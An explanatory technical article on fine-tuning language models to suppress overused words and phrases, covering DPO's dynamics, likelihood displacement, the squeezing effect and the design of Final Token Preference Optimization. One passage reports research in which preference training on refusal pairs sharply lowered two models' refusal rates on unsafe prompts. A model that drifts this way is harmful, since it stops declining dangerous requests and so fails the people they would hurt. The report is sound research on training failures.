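# Preference fine-tuning that suppresses particular tokens, and the role of reference-logit tethering in preventing collapse

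## What does it mean to train particular tokens out of a model?

A large language model writes by predicting one token (a word, a piece of a word or a single character) at a time. Developers sometimes want a finished model to stop using certain words or phrases without changing the rest of its writing. One way to do this is to train the model further on examples that mark the point where an unwanted phrase would begin and give one next token to disfavour there and some to favour. The model usually gives the disfavoured tokens very high scores, so the training has to make large changes. Large changes can damage the rest of the model, in bad cases until it repeats a single word endlessly. Final Token Preference Optimization (FTPO), a method from 2025, tries to prevent this partly by penalising movement away from a saved copy of the original model. It is less settled whether a model needs such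 a penalty to avoid the damage.

### Overused words

The usual reason for suppressing tokens is style. Readers learn to spot machine-written text by its stock phrases, which go by the name "slop". Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, put numbers on the habit. They had each model write 2,000 responses to creative-writing prompts from Reddit, worked out how frequent each word or short phrase $p$ was, and divided by its frequency in human writing:

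$$\rho(p)=\frac{f_{\text{LLM}}(p)}{f_{\text{human}}(p)}$$

The human frequencies for single words came from wordfreq, a library of word frequencies, and those for phrases came from a collection of Reddit fiction and Project Gutenberg books. The name "Elara" appeared 85,513 times more frequently in the output of gemma-3-12b, an open-weight model from Google, than in human text. The ratio was 3,833 for "unsettlingly", 2,882 for "shimmered" and 1,192 for the trigram (three-word sequence) "heart hammered ribs". The trigram count leaves out small words such as "against" and "his".

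The largest of these ratios needs careful interpretation, because human writers hardly ever use the name Elara and even moderate use by a model produces an enormous ratio. Raw counts are in some ways more informative. A version of Mistral Small, a French open-weight model, produced "eyes never leaving" 102 times across 96 prompts. Models also share many of these habits. "Flickered" was among the 120 most overused words for 98.5% of the 67 models that Paech and colleagues profiled. These findings are all from fiction, and a model will overuse different words and phrases in business prose.

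OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) traced the growing use of goblins and gremlins in ChatGPT's metaphors. Use of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. By GPT-5.4, the habit was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. OpenAI compared outputs from training that contained creature words with outputs for the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, a reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style had scored the outputs with creature words higher. Goblin mentions also rose in samples without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as in samples with it, and OpenAI thinks later training on the models' own outputs reinforced them.

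OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so for that model OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt of Codex, its coding tool, never to talk about goblins, raccoons, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The Decoder printed the instruction in *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*.

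None of this was training on particular tokens. Changing the rewards and the data helps the next model, and only a company that runs the whole training process and has found the cause can do it. A prompt instruction can be used on a finished model, but it leaves the weights (the numbers that training adjusts) unchanged. Paech and colleagues regard such instructions as weak and liable to backfire, since naming a forbidden word also puts it in the model's context. Someone who has downloaded gemma-3-12b and wants it to use the name "Elara" less often can't change the rewards it was originally trained on. That person can block the word each time the model generates text, or train the model further.

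### From logits to probabilities

At each step the model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. The softmax function then turns the logits $y$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{y_i}}{\sum_j e^{y_j}}$$

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Suppose the text so far is "Once upon a time, Princess" and the vocabulary has only four tokens (a real one has tens or hundreds of thousands). The numbers below are invented, but the softmax arithmetic is correct up to rounding.

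| Next token | Logit | Probability | Probability after lowering "Elara" by 1 | Probability after lowering "Elara" by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elara | 7 | 93.4% | 83.9% | 8.7% |
| Nadia | 4 | 4.7% | 11.4% | 64.4% |
| Freya | 3 | 1.7% | 4.2% | 23.7% |
| the | 1 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 3.2% |

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all four would leave every probability unchanged. For suppression, the relevant difference is the logit gap, which is the logit of a token the training should favour minus the logit of the one it should suppress. For "Nadia" against "Elara", the gap starts at 4 − 7 = −3.

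To say how far a whole distribution has moved, researchers commonly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on this kind of training, gives the standard definition:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more probability where $Q$ puts little. If $P$ is the altered model and $Q$ is the original, lowering the logit for "Elara" by 1 gives a divergence of about 0.05, and lowering it by 5 gives about 2.19.

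### Why a word is awkward to suppress

The first difficulty is that models work in tokens, which may be only parts of words. Paech and colleagues give the example of "catatonic", which a tokenizer may split into "cat" and "atonic". Penalizing "cat" everywhere would also remove every other word that begins with that token. Penalizing "atonic" comes too late, because the text already contains "cat" and has to continue from there. Phrases are even harder to target, since one like "voice barely above a whisper" begins with an ordinary word that novelists need.

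So the suppression has to depend on context. The token "cat" should become less likely where "catatonic" was about to appear, and stay available elsewhere. FTPO trains on examples built for this. Each one contains the prompt, the model's text up to where a banned phrase began, the first token of that phrase as the rejected token, and a set of chosen tokens that would have made sense there. In the example Paech and colleagues give, the text breaks off after "Princess", the rejected token is "Elara", and the chosen tokens are "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". According to *Auto-Antislop*, Paech's documentation for the accompanying software, examples usually have four or more chosen tokens.

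The training still makes some acceptable phrases less likely. If the model was about to write "voice barely above a whisper", the example lowers the probability of "voice" at that position, which also makes "voice cracked" less likely. This probably matters little where several other continuations would work.

The harder problem is that the rejected token's logit has to fall a long way. The token typically leads by a large margin, as Paech points out, and that lead is why the phrase is overused. In the table, lowering the logit of "Elara" by 1 still leaves its probability at 83.9%, and a reader would hardly notice the difference. The logit has to fall by 3 to draw level with "Nadia", and at that point "Elara" still comes up about 41% of the time. Getting it below 10% takes a fall of nearly 5.

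### Fine-tuning on preference pairs

Fine-tuning means continuing to adjust the weights of a model that has already been through its main training. Engineers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before fine-tuning, called the reference model, so they can measure how far the fine-tuned model has moved from it.

Many also avoid changing the original weights directly. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it:

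$$W=W_0+BA$$

For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an adapter of rank 10 trains 20,000 numbers instead of a million. $B$ starts at zero, so the adapted model starts out identical to the reference, and switching the adapter off recovers the reference at any time. Paech and colleagues trained adapters of rank 256 for FTPO, a higher rank than usual, because they found that high ranks let the model learn more of the preferences with less damage.

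The training data come as preference pairs. In ordinary use a pair is a prompt with two complete answers, one of which a person or another model has judged better. The best-known way to learn from such pairs is Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[s(y_c)-s(y_r)]\big)\Big],\qquad s(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

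Here $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ is the rejected one. $\pi_\theta(y)$ is the probability of answer $y$ given the prompt under the model being trained, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ is its probability under the reference model. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset, and $\sigma(u)=1/(1+e^{-u})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1. The term $s(y)$ measures, on a log scale, how much more likely an answer has become since training began. The loss falls as the difference $s(y_c)-s(y_r)$ grows.

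DPO can also train on single tokens, and then the formula becomes simpler. Both tokens follow the same text, so the softmax denominators cancel and only the logit gap $\Delta$ is left:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

In the princess example $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −3. Lowering "Elara" by 5 makes $\Delta$ equal to +2, a shift of 5.

The remaining symbol, $\beta$, controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. Rafailov and colleagues derived their loss from an older objective, which rewards good answers and subtracts $\beta$ times the model's KL divergence from the reference, so a larger $\beta$ penalizes departures more. DPO has no separate KL penalty, and $\beta$ instead multiplies the shift inside the loss. With $\beta=1$, a shift of 5 logits lowers the loss as much as a shift of 50 does with $\beta=0.1$. With a small $\beta$,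 the model therefore has to move further from the reference before the loss on a pair becomes small.

### Drift, degradation and collapse

Any successful suppression moves the model away from its reference, and this movement is called drift. Some drift is necessary, because "Elara" cannot become unlikely unless some logits change. A fair amount can also be harmless. When Paech and colleagues trained gemma-3-12b with FTPO at its default settings, the logits of rejected tokens fell by 3.93 on average, while an AI judge's score for the model's writing went from 67.80 to 67.89. This suggests that a drop of that size need not hurt the prose, but it does not rule out losses elsewhere, because the judge assessed qualities such as coherence, grammar and repetition in stories.

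Drift is still worth watching, because a large KL divergence between the trained and the original model may be a warning that the model has forgotten some of its earlier tasks. Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues in which this divergence predicted the amount of forgetting with an $R^2$ of 0.96 (1 would be a perfect fit). Those models were learning new tasks, not unlearning a phrase, so the relationship may be looser for suppression.

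Degradation is a measurable loss of quality, diversity or ability in a model whose text is still usable. Its stories may use a narrower vocabulary, for example, or it may make more arithmetic mistakes. A casual reader can miss degradation, and establishing it requires comparing the model with the reference model on the same tests.

In collapse, one or a few tokens dominate regardless of context, and the output turns into repetition. If training accidentally pushed the logit of "the" in the princess example from 1 to 12, its probability would be about 99.3%. If the same thing happened after every other text, including text that already ended in "the", the model would write "the the the" until something stopped it. Paech and colleagues saw a model repeat a single word over and over after they effectively disabled one of FTPO's safeguards. No sharp line separates collapse from severe degradation,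 and a model that writes three good pages and then starts to loop could reasonably count as either.

The phrase "model collapse" has a second, more common meaning. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) uses it for the decay that sets in when each generation of models trains on text from the one before. Rare patterns disappear first, and the output grows more uniform. Both kinds of collapse can have much the same result, since in a loop with no human text, probability eventually concentrates on a single token or sequence. But this decay comes from the data and builds up over several generations, whereas suppression training can collapse a model within one short run, even if its original training data were sound. Mixing fresh human text into each generation's training data is a standard remedy for the decay, but it does not stop a preference loss from pushing a logit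 too far.

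## Why does widening the gap between two tokens move the rest of the model?

When DPO trains a model to prefer "Nadia" to "Elara" after "Once upon a time, Princess", the loss for that pair acts directly on only two logits, pushing "Nadia" up and "Elara" down. But the model computes all its logits from one internal state, and training changes that state, so the logits of other tokens move too, and sometimes one of them overtakes that of the chosen token.

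### The loss for one pair of tokens

The chosen and rejected tokens follow the same text, so the softmax denominator $Z$ cancels and leaves only the logit gap:

$$\log p_c-\log p_r=(y_c-\log Z)-(y_r-\log Z)=y_c-y_r=\Delta$$

Here $y_c$ and $y_r$ are the logits of the two tokens. The same cancellation happens in the reference model. The DPO loss therefore depends on a single number, $u=\Delta-\Delta_{\text{ref}}$, which is how much the logit gap has grown since training began. Its derivatives are

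$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_c}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_r}=+\beta\,\sigma(-\beta u),\qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial y_j}=0\ \text{ for every other token } j$$

Gradient descent adjusts the weights by moving against these derivatives. If the logits could move independently, each step would raise "Nadia" and lower "Elara" by equal amounts and leave "Freya" and "the" unchanged.

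The loss depends only on the gap between the two target logits. Raising both "Nadia" and "Elara" by 10 does not change $u$, so the loss does not keep the pair near its original level. It does not hold the non-target logits (those of all the other tokens) in place either. Its derivative with respect to the logit of "the" is zero, so the loss does not push on that logit, but it also does not change if something else moves it. The reference model does not prevent these shifts, because it contributes only the constant $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ to each example.

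### How slowly DPO stops pushing

The push on each of the two logits has strength $\beta\sigma(-\beta u)$. It starts at $\beta/2$ and fades as the gap grows, without ever reaching zero. How fast it fades depends heavily on $\beta$:

| Growth in the logit gap ($u$) | Share of initial push left at β = 0.1 | Share of initial push left at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 76% | 1.3% |
| 10 | 54% | 0.01% |
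| 20 | 24% | less than 0.000001% |

In the princess example the gap starts at −3, so $u=20$ means a gap of 17, which makes "Nadia" about 24 million times as likely as "Elara". A gap of 7 would already make it about 1,100 times as likely, and few readers would notice the difference between the two gaps. Yet with $\beta=0.1$, the push to widen the gap at $u=20$ is still almost a quarter of its initial strength.

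A preference loss's demand is the gap size beyond which the loss stops pushing the two tokens apart. DPO has no finite demand, but $\beta$ determines how large the gap becomes before the push is negligible. A smaller $\beta$ starts with a weaker push, 0.05 against 0.5 in this comparison. Once the gap has grown by a little over 3, however, the smaller $\beta$ pushes harder in absolute terms as well as relative to its initial push.

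Ren's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, treats this fading as useful because it gives smaller updates to pairs that the model already separates well. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, argue that it comes too late. They study vision-language models, which take images as well as text, and are concerned about rejected answers that have become unlikely but not extremely so. They locate the problem where $\sigma(\beta u)$ is between roughly 0.8 and 0.99. For a single-token pair, that range corresponds to growth in the gap of about 14 to 46 logits at $\beta=0.1$, or about 1.4 to 4.6 at $\beta=1$.

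Zhang and colleagues think the problem is worst at high $\beta$, because $\beta$ multiplies whatever push is left. That is true at a given value of $\sigma(\beta u)$, but for a given growth in the gap beyond about 3 logits, the higher $\beta$ leaves the smaller push, as in the comparison above. They shrink the rejected answer's term in the loss as that answer becomes improbable. A 72-billion-parameter model fine-tuned this way scored 142.6 on a standard measure of caption quality, against 136.9 with ordinary DPO. The recipe also changed an earlier stage of training, but in their ablations most of the gain came from the shrinking weight.

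### How the other tokens move

Just before the softmax, the model has condensed the text so far into a list of a few thousand numbers, called the hidden state $h$. Each token $j$ has its own output vector $w_j$ of the same length, and its logit is the inner product of the two (multiply matching entries and add up the results):

$$y_j=w_j\cdot h$$

The logit gap is then $(w_c-w_r)\cdot h$, and the quickest way to widen it by changing the hidden state is to move $h$ in the direction $w_c-w_r$. A step of size $\eta$ in that direction changes every logit in the vocabulary:

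$$\text{change in } y_j=\eta\,v_j,\qquad v_j=w_j\cdot(w_c-w_r)$$

A non-target token's logit stays the same only if its output vector is perpendicular to $w_c-w_r$. The output vectors of 100,000 tokens cannot all be perpendicular to one another in a space of a few thousand dimensions, so some non-target logits will almost certainly change.

A small invented example has three tokens and a hidden state of two numbers. The chosen token's output vector is (1, 0) and the rejected token's is (0, 1). The third token, a bystander absent from the training example, has the output vector (2, −1). The hidden state starts at (4, 6), and the bystander's logit includes a constant −3, so the starting logits are 4, 6 and −1. Each training step moves the hidden state by (1, −1), the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's.

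| Steps | Chosen logit | Rejected logit | Bystander logit | Chosen probability | Rejected probability | Bystander probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 11.9% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 8 | 26.8% | 0.5% | 72.7% |

The bystander's logit rises by 3 per step because its vector points strongly along the direction of movement, while the chosen token's rises by only 1. After two steps the training appears to have worked. After three, the bystander is the most likely token, and a fourth step would leave the chosen token at 4.7%, well below where it started. Yet the logit gap between the chosen and rejected tokens widens at every step. Preference accuracy, the share of training examples in which the chosen token scores higher than the rejected one, would count this example as a success from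 the second step onward.

The turning point follows from the softmax. As the hidden state moves a distance $s$ in this direction, the chosen token's log-probability changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\log p_c}{ds}=v_c-\sum_j p_j v_j$$

The chosen token becomes more likely as long as its logit rises by more than the average change in all the logits, weighted by each token's probability. At the start, the rejected token has most of the probability and its logit is falling, so the average change is about −0.8 and the chosen token becomes more likely. After two steps, the average change has reached 1.3 while the chosen token's logit rises by only 1, so the chosen token starts to become less likely.

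A push that fades slowly does harm here. The table uses equal steps, but DPO's push would shrink with each step. After the second step, when the chosen token was ahead, less than 4% of the push would be left at $\beta=1$, compared with about 80% at $\beta=0.1$.

The same weights compute the hidden state for every text, so an update made for "Princess" can shift the logits after "The committee concluded that". In a real model, the size of the shift depends on how similarly the model represents the two texts.

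### Likelihood displacement

By 2024 several groups had noticed that DPO often made the preferred answers less likely, even as the gap between preferred and rejected answers grew. Researchers attributed this to limited model capacity, large datasets, answers that differed by only a few characters, or the supervised training that usually comes before DPO. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named the phenomenon likelihood displacement and reproduced it without most of these proposed causes. They trained three models (OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B) on one prompt at a time, with a single token as the preferred answer and another as the rejected one. Each prompt gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed.

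Training OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never" reduced the probability of "No" from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. The drop was smaller in Gemma-2B, where "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44. Some of the displacement was harmless. Training Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No" reduced "Yes" from 0.99 to 0.03, but the probability went to variants such as lowercase "yes". Models that had skipped the supervised stage gave similar results.

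Razin and colleagues use the quantity $v_j$ above to explain where the probability goes. Among tokens that are neither chosen nor rejected, those whose output vectors align best with $w_c-w_r$ gain the most. If the two tokens are "No" and "Never", subtracting one vector from the other removes much of the meaning they share. What remains may have little to do with refusal or disagreement, and it can point towards "Yes".

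That is a concern for token suppression, because a good replacement has to fit the same slot as the word it replaces. "Nadia" and "Elara" are both names for a princess, so the difference between their vectors may contain little that means "name". However, the models in these experiments mostly started by strongly favouring the preferred token. In suppression, the rejected token usually starts with most of the probability, and the formula of Razin and colleagues then implies that the chosen token must gain at first. The risk comes later, when training keeps widening the gap after the rejected token has become unlikely.

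Their most serious result came from training on whole answers. They had Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct each write two answers to every unsafe prompt in a benchmark, then trained each model with DPO to prefer refusals. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were already refusals, so the training often had to favor one refusal over another. Both models ended up refusing less often. On the training prompts, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar drops on test prompts.

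Razin and colleagues prevented the drop by keeping only the 5% of pairs whose two answers had the least similar hidden states, according to a score they designed. This filter can't distinguish between single-token pairs, because both tokens in a pair follow the same text and so have the same hidden state, which makes every pair's score zero. A filter for suppression data would have to compare output vectors instead.

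They also proved that if the hidden state stays fixed and training on one single-token pair changes only the output vectors, the chosen token can never become less likely. Displacement of the kind in the worked example therefore requires the hidden state to move. Ordinary fine-tuning allows this, as does LoRA when its adapters are in the model's inner layers.

Even if the hidden states stayed fixed, the effect would spread to other contexts. Training adds a multiple of $h$ to the chosen token's output vector and subtracts the same amount from the rejected token's. In any other text with hidden state $h'$, the chosen logit then rises and the rejected logit falls in proportion to $h\cdot h'$. Razin and colleagues found that this product was positive for every pair of prompts they checked within one subset of their data. A thousand examples favouring "Nadia" could therefore make "Nadia" more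 likely in many places where a name doesn't belong.

### Gradient entanglement

A second group described the problem in terms of the weights. The gradient of an answer's log-probability is the direction in which changing the weights raises that log-probability fastest. Write $g_c$ for the chosen answer's gradient and $g_r$ for the rejected answer's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*, showed that one small DPO step changes the two log-probabilities by approximately

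$$\delta\log\pi_c\approx C\left(\|g_c\|^2-g_c\cdot g_r\right),\qquad \delta\log\pi_r\approx C\left(g_c\cdot g_r-\|g_r\|^2\right)$$

where $C$ is a positive number that includes the step size and DPO's fading push. They called this dependence of each answer on the other's gradient "gradient entanglement". If $\|g_c\|^2=1$, $\|g_r\|^2=4$ and $g_c\cdot g_r=1.5$, the chosen answer's log-probability falls by $0.5C$ and the rejected answer's by $2.5C$. The gap between them grows by $2C$, as the loss requires, but both answers have become less likely. The chosen answer rises and the rejected one falls only when $g_c\cdot g_r$ is smaller than both squared lengths.

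Long answers often break that condition because they share so many tokens. Suppose two answers are the same except for one word in the middle. Under the assumptions of Yuan and colleagues, the chosen word becomes more likely, the shared words before it stay equally likely, and the shared words after it become less likely in the chosen answer. A longer shared ending therefore lowers the chosen answer's probability further.

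One test of this used GPT-2 small, an early language model, to label tweets as positive or negative. When each answer was one word, the chosen answer became more likely. When the word "sentiment" followed the label, the chosen answer became less likely, and a longer ending ("sentiment based on my judgement") made the fall steeper.

Single-token training mostly avoids this problem because the responses have no shared ending to cause it. Yuan and colleagues also proved that, for a single-token pair with frozen hidden states and probability spread evenly over several tokens, the chosen token gains probability and the rejected token loses it. But when Razin and colleagues let the hidden states move, they saw single chosen tokens collapse from near certainty. The GPT-2 test used two words of opposite meaning, so it is weak evidence about pairs as close as "No" and "Never". The general formula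 still applies to single tokens, but once the hidden states can change, the two tokens are no longer guaranteed to move in the right directions.

### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described another mechanism in 2024, which they called the squeezing effect. It occurs when training lowers the probability of one answer without specifying a replacement. For a single token, a step of size $\eta$ lowers the rejected logit by $\eta(1-p_r)$ and raises each other logit by $\eta p_j$, so the most likely of the other tokens gets the largest boost.

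In the princess example, after the logit of "Elara" has dropped by 5, the probabilities are 8.7% for "Elara", 64.4% for "Nadia", 23.7% for "Freya" and 3.2% for "the". One further step of size 1 against "Elara" alone changes them to 2.2%, 76.9%, 18.8% and 2.1%. "Elara" lost 6.5 points, but "Nadia" gained 12.5, because "Freya" and "the" also lost probability even though the step did not target them. Ren adds that the effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected answer is already unlikely. It is therefore a poor idea to keep pushing down an answer that the model has almost stopped giving.

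DPO raises the chosen answer and lowers the rejected one, and when each is a single token, the raising exactly cancels the squeeze caused by the lowering. Raising the chosen token changes the logits in proportion to $e_c-p$, where $p$ is the list of all token probabilities and $e_c$ is a list with 1 for the chosen token and 0 elsewhere. Lowering the rejected token contributes $p-e_r$, where $e_r$ is the same kind of list for the rejected token. When the two are added, $p$ cancels and leaves $e_c-e_r$, so only the two target logits move. This agrees with the zero derivative for every other token at the start of the section.

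Razin and colleagues used this cancellation to argue that squeezing cannot fully explain likelihood displacement. Ren accepts the cancellation when two answers follow the same text, but points out that they do so only up to the first token where they differ. After that, each answer has its own preceding text, so the pushes no longer match and squeezing can build up over the rest of the sequence. In a small simulation with 16 tokens, he trained on random sequences, half as positive examples and half as negative. The predictions became more peaked, whereas training on positive examples alone made them flatter.

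Ren also tracked language models of up to 3 billion parameters during DPO. The probability they assigned fell for nearly all the answers he measured, including the preferred ones and random text that never appeared in training. That probability moved to whichever token the model already ranked first at each position. Ren connects this with the repetitive output that sometimes follows DPO, because a model that assigns very high probability to a few common tokens can keep repeating them.

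If squeezing is worst for unlikely rejected answers, then making those answers more likely before DPO should reduce the damage. Ren's proposed remedy does this by first training models on both the preferred and the rejected answers, then running DPO as usual. After four epochs (passes through the data) of DPO, ChatGPT as judge preferred the resulting answers to those from the standard procedure 69% of the time, and Claude did so 60% of the time. Before DPO, both judges had preferred them 47% of the time. This is decent evidence that very unlikely rejected answers cause part of the problem, although the extra training also changed other things about the models.

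A single-token pair has no later positions where squeezing could accumulate. Squeezing also doesn't accumulate across examples if only the output vectors change, because each update then alters only two tokens' vectors. The remaining effect comes from the movement of hidden states, so the worked example with the bystander is a better guide to suppression training than squeezing is. Squeezing would apply in full to a loss that penalised "Elara" without favouring anything in its place.

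### Later work on negative updates

More recent papers have refined the account of squeezing and questioned whether it is always harmful. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) trace the effect to curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the logits move. Under a negative update, the difference between the model's probabilities and the target label grows fastest in the directions of highest curvature. They trained a simple three-class classifier to choose class 0, then trained it against class 1. Class 1 became less likely, as intended, but class 2 did too, and only class 0 became more likely.

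As a remedy, Luo and colleagues adapt sharpness-aware minimization, which computes each update from a slightly shifted copy of the weights to favour flatter regions of the loss. They shift only the output layer, which adds almost no computation. In tests on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, sharpness-aware training made the chosen answers more likely and kept the model's most confident answers from becoming even more likely.

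The paper goes too far in treating squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. Its theory holds the hidden states fixed, and Razin and colleagues proved that under that condition, a chosen token trained as part of a single-token pair cannot lose probability. The curvature argument explains well what a negative update does by itself, but it doesn't explain why "No" lost probability in the experiment with "Never".

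In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) object more broadly that the effect of one update need not persist through a whole training run. They split DPO's loss into a positive half, which raises the probability of preferred answers, and a negative half, which lowers the probability of rejected ones. For each saved version of the model, they then measured whether each half was moving it towards or away from the answers that the fully trained model gave to new prompts.

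On new prompts of the same kind as the training data, the positive half accounted for most of the model's movement towards its final answers, and the negative half had no clear effect. On prompts from a related but separate dataset, the positive half moved the model towards its final answers early in training, while the negative half held it back. Later in training, the negative half moved the model towards those answers instead. The pattern appeared in both Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B.

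The final answers could be bad, so moving towards them is not necessarily an improvement. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the negative half early in training, and in a separate run removed the positive half late. Both changes lowered the model's win rate. They conclude that early negative updates usefully restrain the model, and that later ones may help it apply what it has learned to unfamiliar prompts. A version of DPO that gradually shifted weight from the positive half to the negative half beat standard DPO on all the models they tried.

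These experiments used whole answers judged for general helpfulness, so the timing may well differ for single tokens. But suppression depends on the same kind of generalisation. The training examples cover only a small fraction of the places where a model might write "Elara", and the word becomes rarer in new stories only because an update made in one context carries over to others. It carries over through the same shared weights that let a bystander token overtake "Nadia".

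## How does Final Token Preference Optimization limit the update?

FTPO trains only at points where the model had several other good ways to continue. It stops widening a logit gap once the gap reaches a fixed margin, and it penalises movement away from the reference model's logits. Paech and colleagues also froze most of the model and ended training early. Because these restraints act together, a good result with FTPO alone is not enough to tell which of them mattered.

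### From overused phrases to training examples

The pipeline begins by comparing a first batch of the model's stories with human writing, and the most overused words and phrases become the ban list. The configuration that Paech and colleagues published for gemma-3-12b lists 1,000 single words, 500 bigrams (two-word sequences) and 500 trigrams. Of these 2,000 entries, 480 never occur in the human texts. A pattern is listed only if it appears in answers to at least three different prompts, so a heroine's name repeated throughout one long story is excluded.

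The model then writes a second batch of stories with the ban list in force. A program called the Antislop Sampler stores each token along with the model's scores at that step, and compares the growing text with the list. When a banned phrase appears, the sampler returns to the first token of the phrase, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The reduction is

$$p_{\text{new}}=p_{\text{old}}\cdot 10^{-10s}$$

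where $s$, the ban strength, runs from 0 to 1. At $s=0.2$ the probability drops by a factor of 100, and at $s=1$ by a factor of ten billion. Waiting for the complete phrase avoids the problem with "catatonic", because "cat" triggers nothing unless "atonic" follows it.

The replacement must also pass a min-p filter, which discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. Paech and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for an essay on tapestry weaving when "tapestry" is banned. After "The art of", the model gives "Tapestry" a probability of 0.99 and the runner-up, "Mural", 0.0005. A ban strength of 0.2 lowers "Tapestry" to 0.0099. "Mural" has only about 5% of that probability, below the example's 10% threshold, so "Tapestry" is still the only candidate. The sampler accepts it and ignores that occurrence from then on, since otherwise it would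 backtrack forever.

The sampler can suppress phrases without training, but each time it backtracks, it discards text it has already generated. Paech and colleagues measured a 69% drop in generation speed with 1,000 banned patterns and a 96% drop with 8,000. They regard these as worst cases, since few users need lists that long. Training builds the suppression into the weights, so the model can generate at its normal speed.

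Each backtrack also supplies a training example, in which the first token of the banned phrase is the rejected token and the alternatives that survive the filter are the chosen tokens. The published configuration drops any example with fewer than four chosen tokens. This removes most cases like the tapestry essay, where the banned word is the only sensible one and a model that learned to avoid it would write worse.

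The remaining examples are spread very unevenly across phrases, because the phrases a model overuses most cause far more backtracks than those near the bottom of the list. The software therefore discards some examples with the most common rejected tokens and, less aggressively, some with the most common chosen tokens. The setting is 0.8 for rejected tokens and 0.2 for chosen tokens, on a scale where 0 means no thinning and 0.9 means strong thinning.

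Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026), which Paech also wrote, shows why limiting the update matters. The company used FTPO on reasoning models that fall into "doom loops", repeating a passage until they reach the length limit. Its software finds passages that repeat at least four times over at least 60 characters, and takes the first token of the first repeat as the rejected token. In an early version of one model, " the" started 11.4% of the loops, " So" 4.5% and "Wait" 2.6%. A model needs all of these words, and Liquid AI reports that suppressing them too much worsens its reasoning.

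### The preference term and its margin

FTPO's loss adds a preference term to two penalties for moving away from the reference model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FTPO}}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}+\lambda_{\text{target}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}+\lambda_{\text{nontarget}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nontarget}}$$

The preference term compares every chosen token $c$ in the set $C$ with the rejected token $r$. With $\Delta_c=y_c-y_r$ as the logit gap and $m$ as the margin, it is

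$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pref}}=\frac{\sum_{c\in C}w_c\,\text{softplus}(m-\Delta_c)}{\sum_{c\in C}w_c},\qquad w_c=\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{m-\Delta_c}{m},\,0,\,1\right)$$

The softplus function is $\log(1+e^x)$. It is close to $x$ when $x$ is large and positive, about 0.69 when $x$ is 0, and close to 0 when $x$ is large and negative. With the default margin of 2, a chosen token that trails the rejected one by 4 logits therefore adds about 6 to the loss.

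The clamp keeps the taper weight $w_c$ between 0 and 1. The weight is 1 while the chosen token is behind or level with the rejected one, then falls linearly as the chosen token pulls ahead, reaching 0 when its lead equals the margin $m$. Beyond that point, the token contributes nothing to the preference loss. This cutoff is called margin clipping, and at the default margin it takes effect once the chosen token is about 7.4 times as likely as the rejected one.

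The softplus part of the loss, $\text{softplus}(m-\Delta)$, equals $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$, which is the single-token DPO loss with $\beta=1$ and the margin in place of the reference gap. DPO therefore rewards widening the gap from wherever it began, whereas FTPO rewards reaching a gap of a particular size. Suppose "Nadia" already leads "Elara" by 3 logits when training starts, which can happen because sampling is random and occasionally begins a banned phrase with an unlikely token. DPO would push on that pair with its full initial strength, but FTPO's preference term would not push on it.

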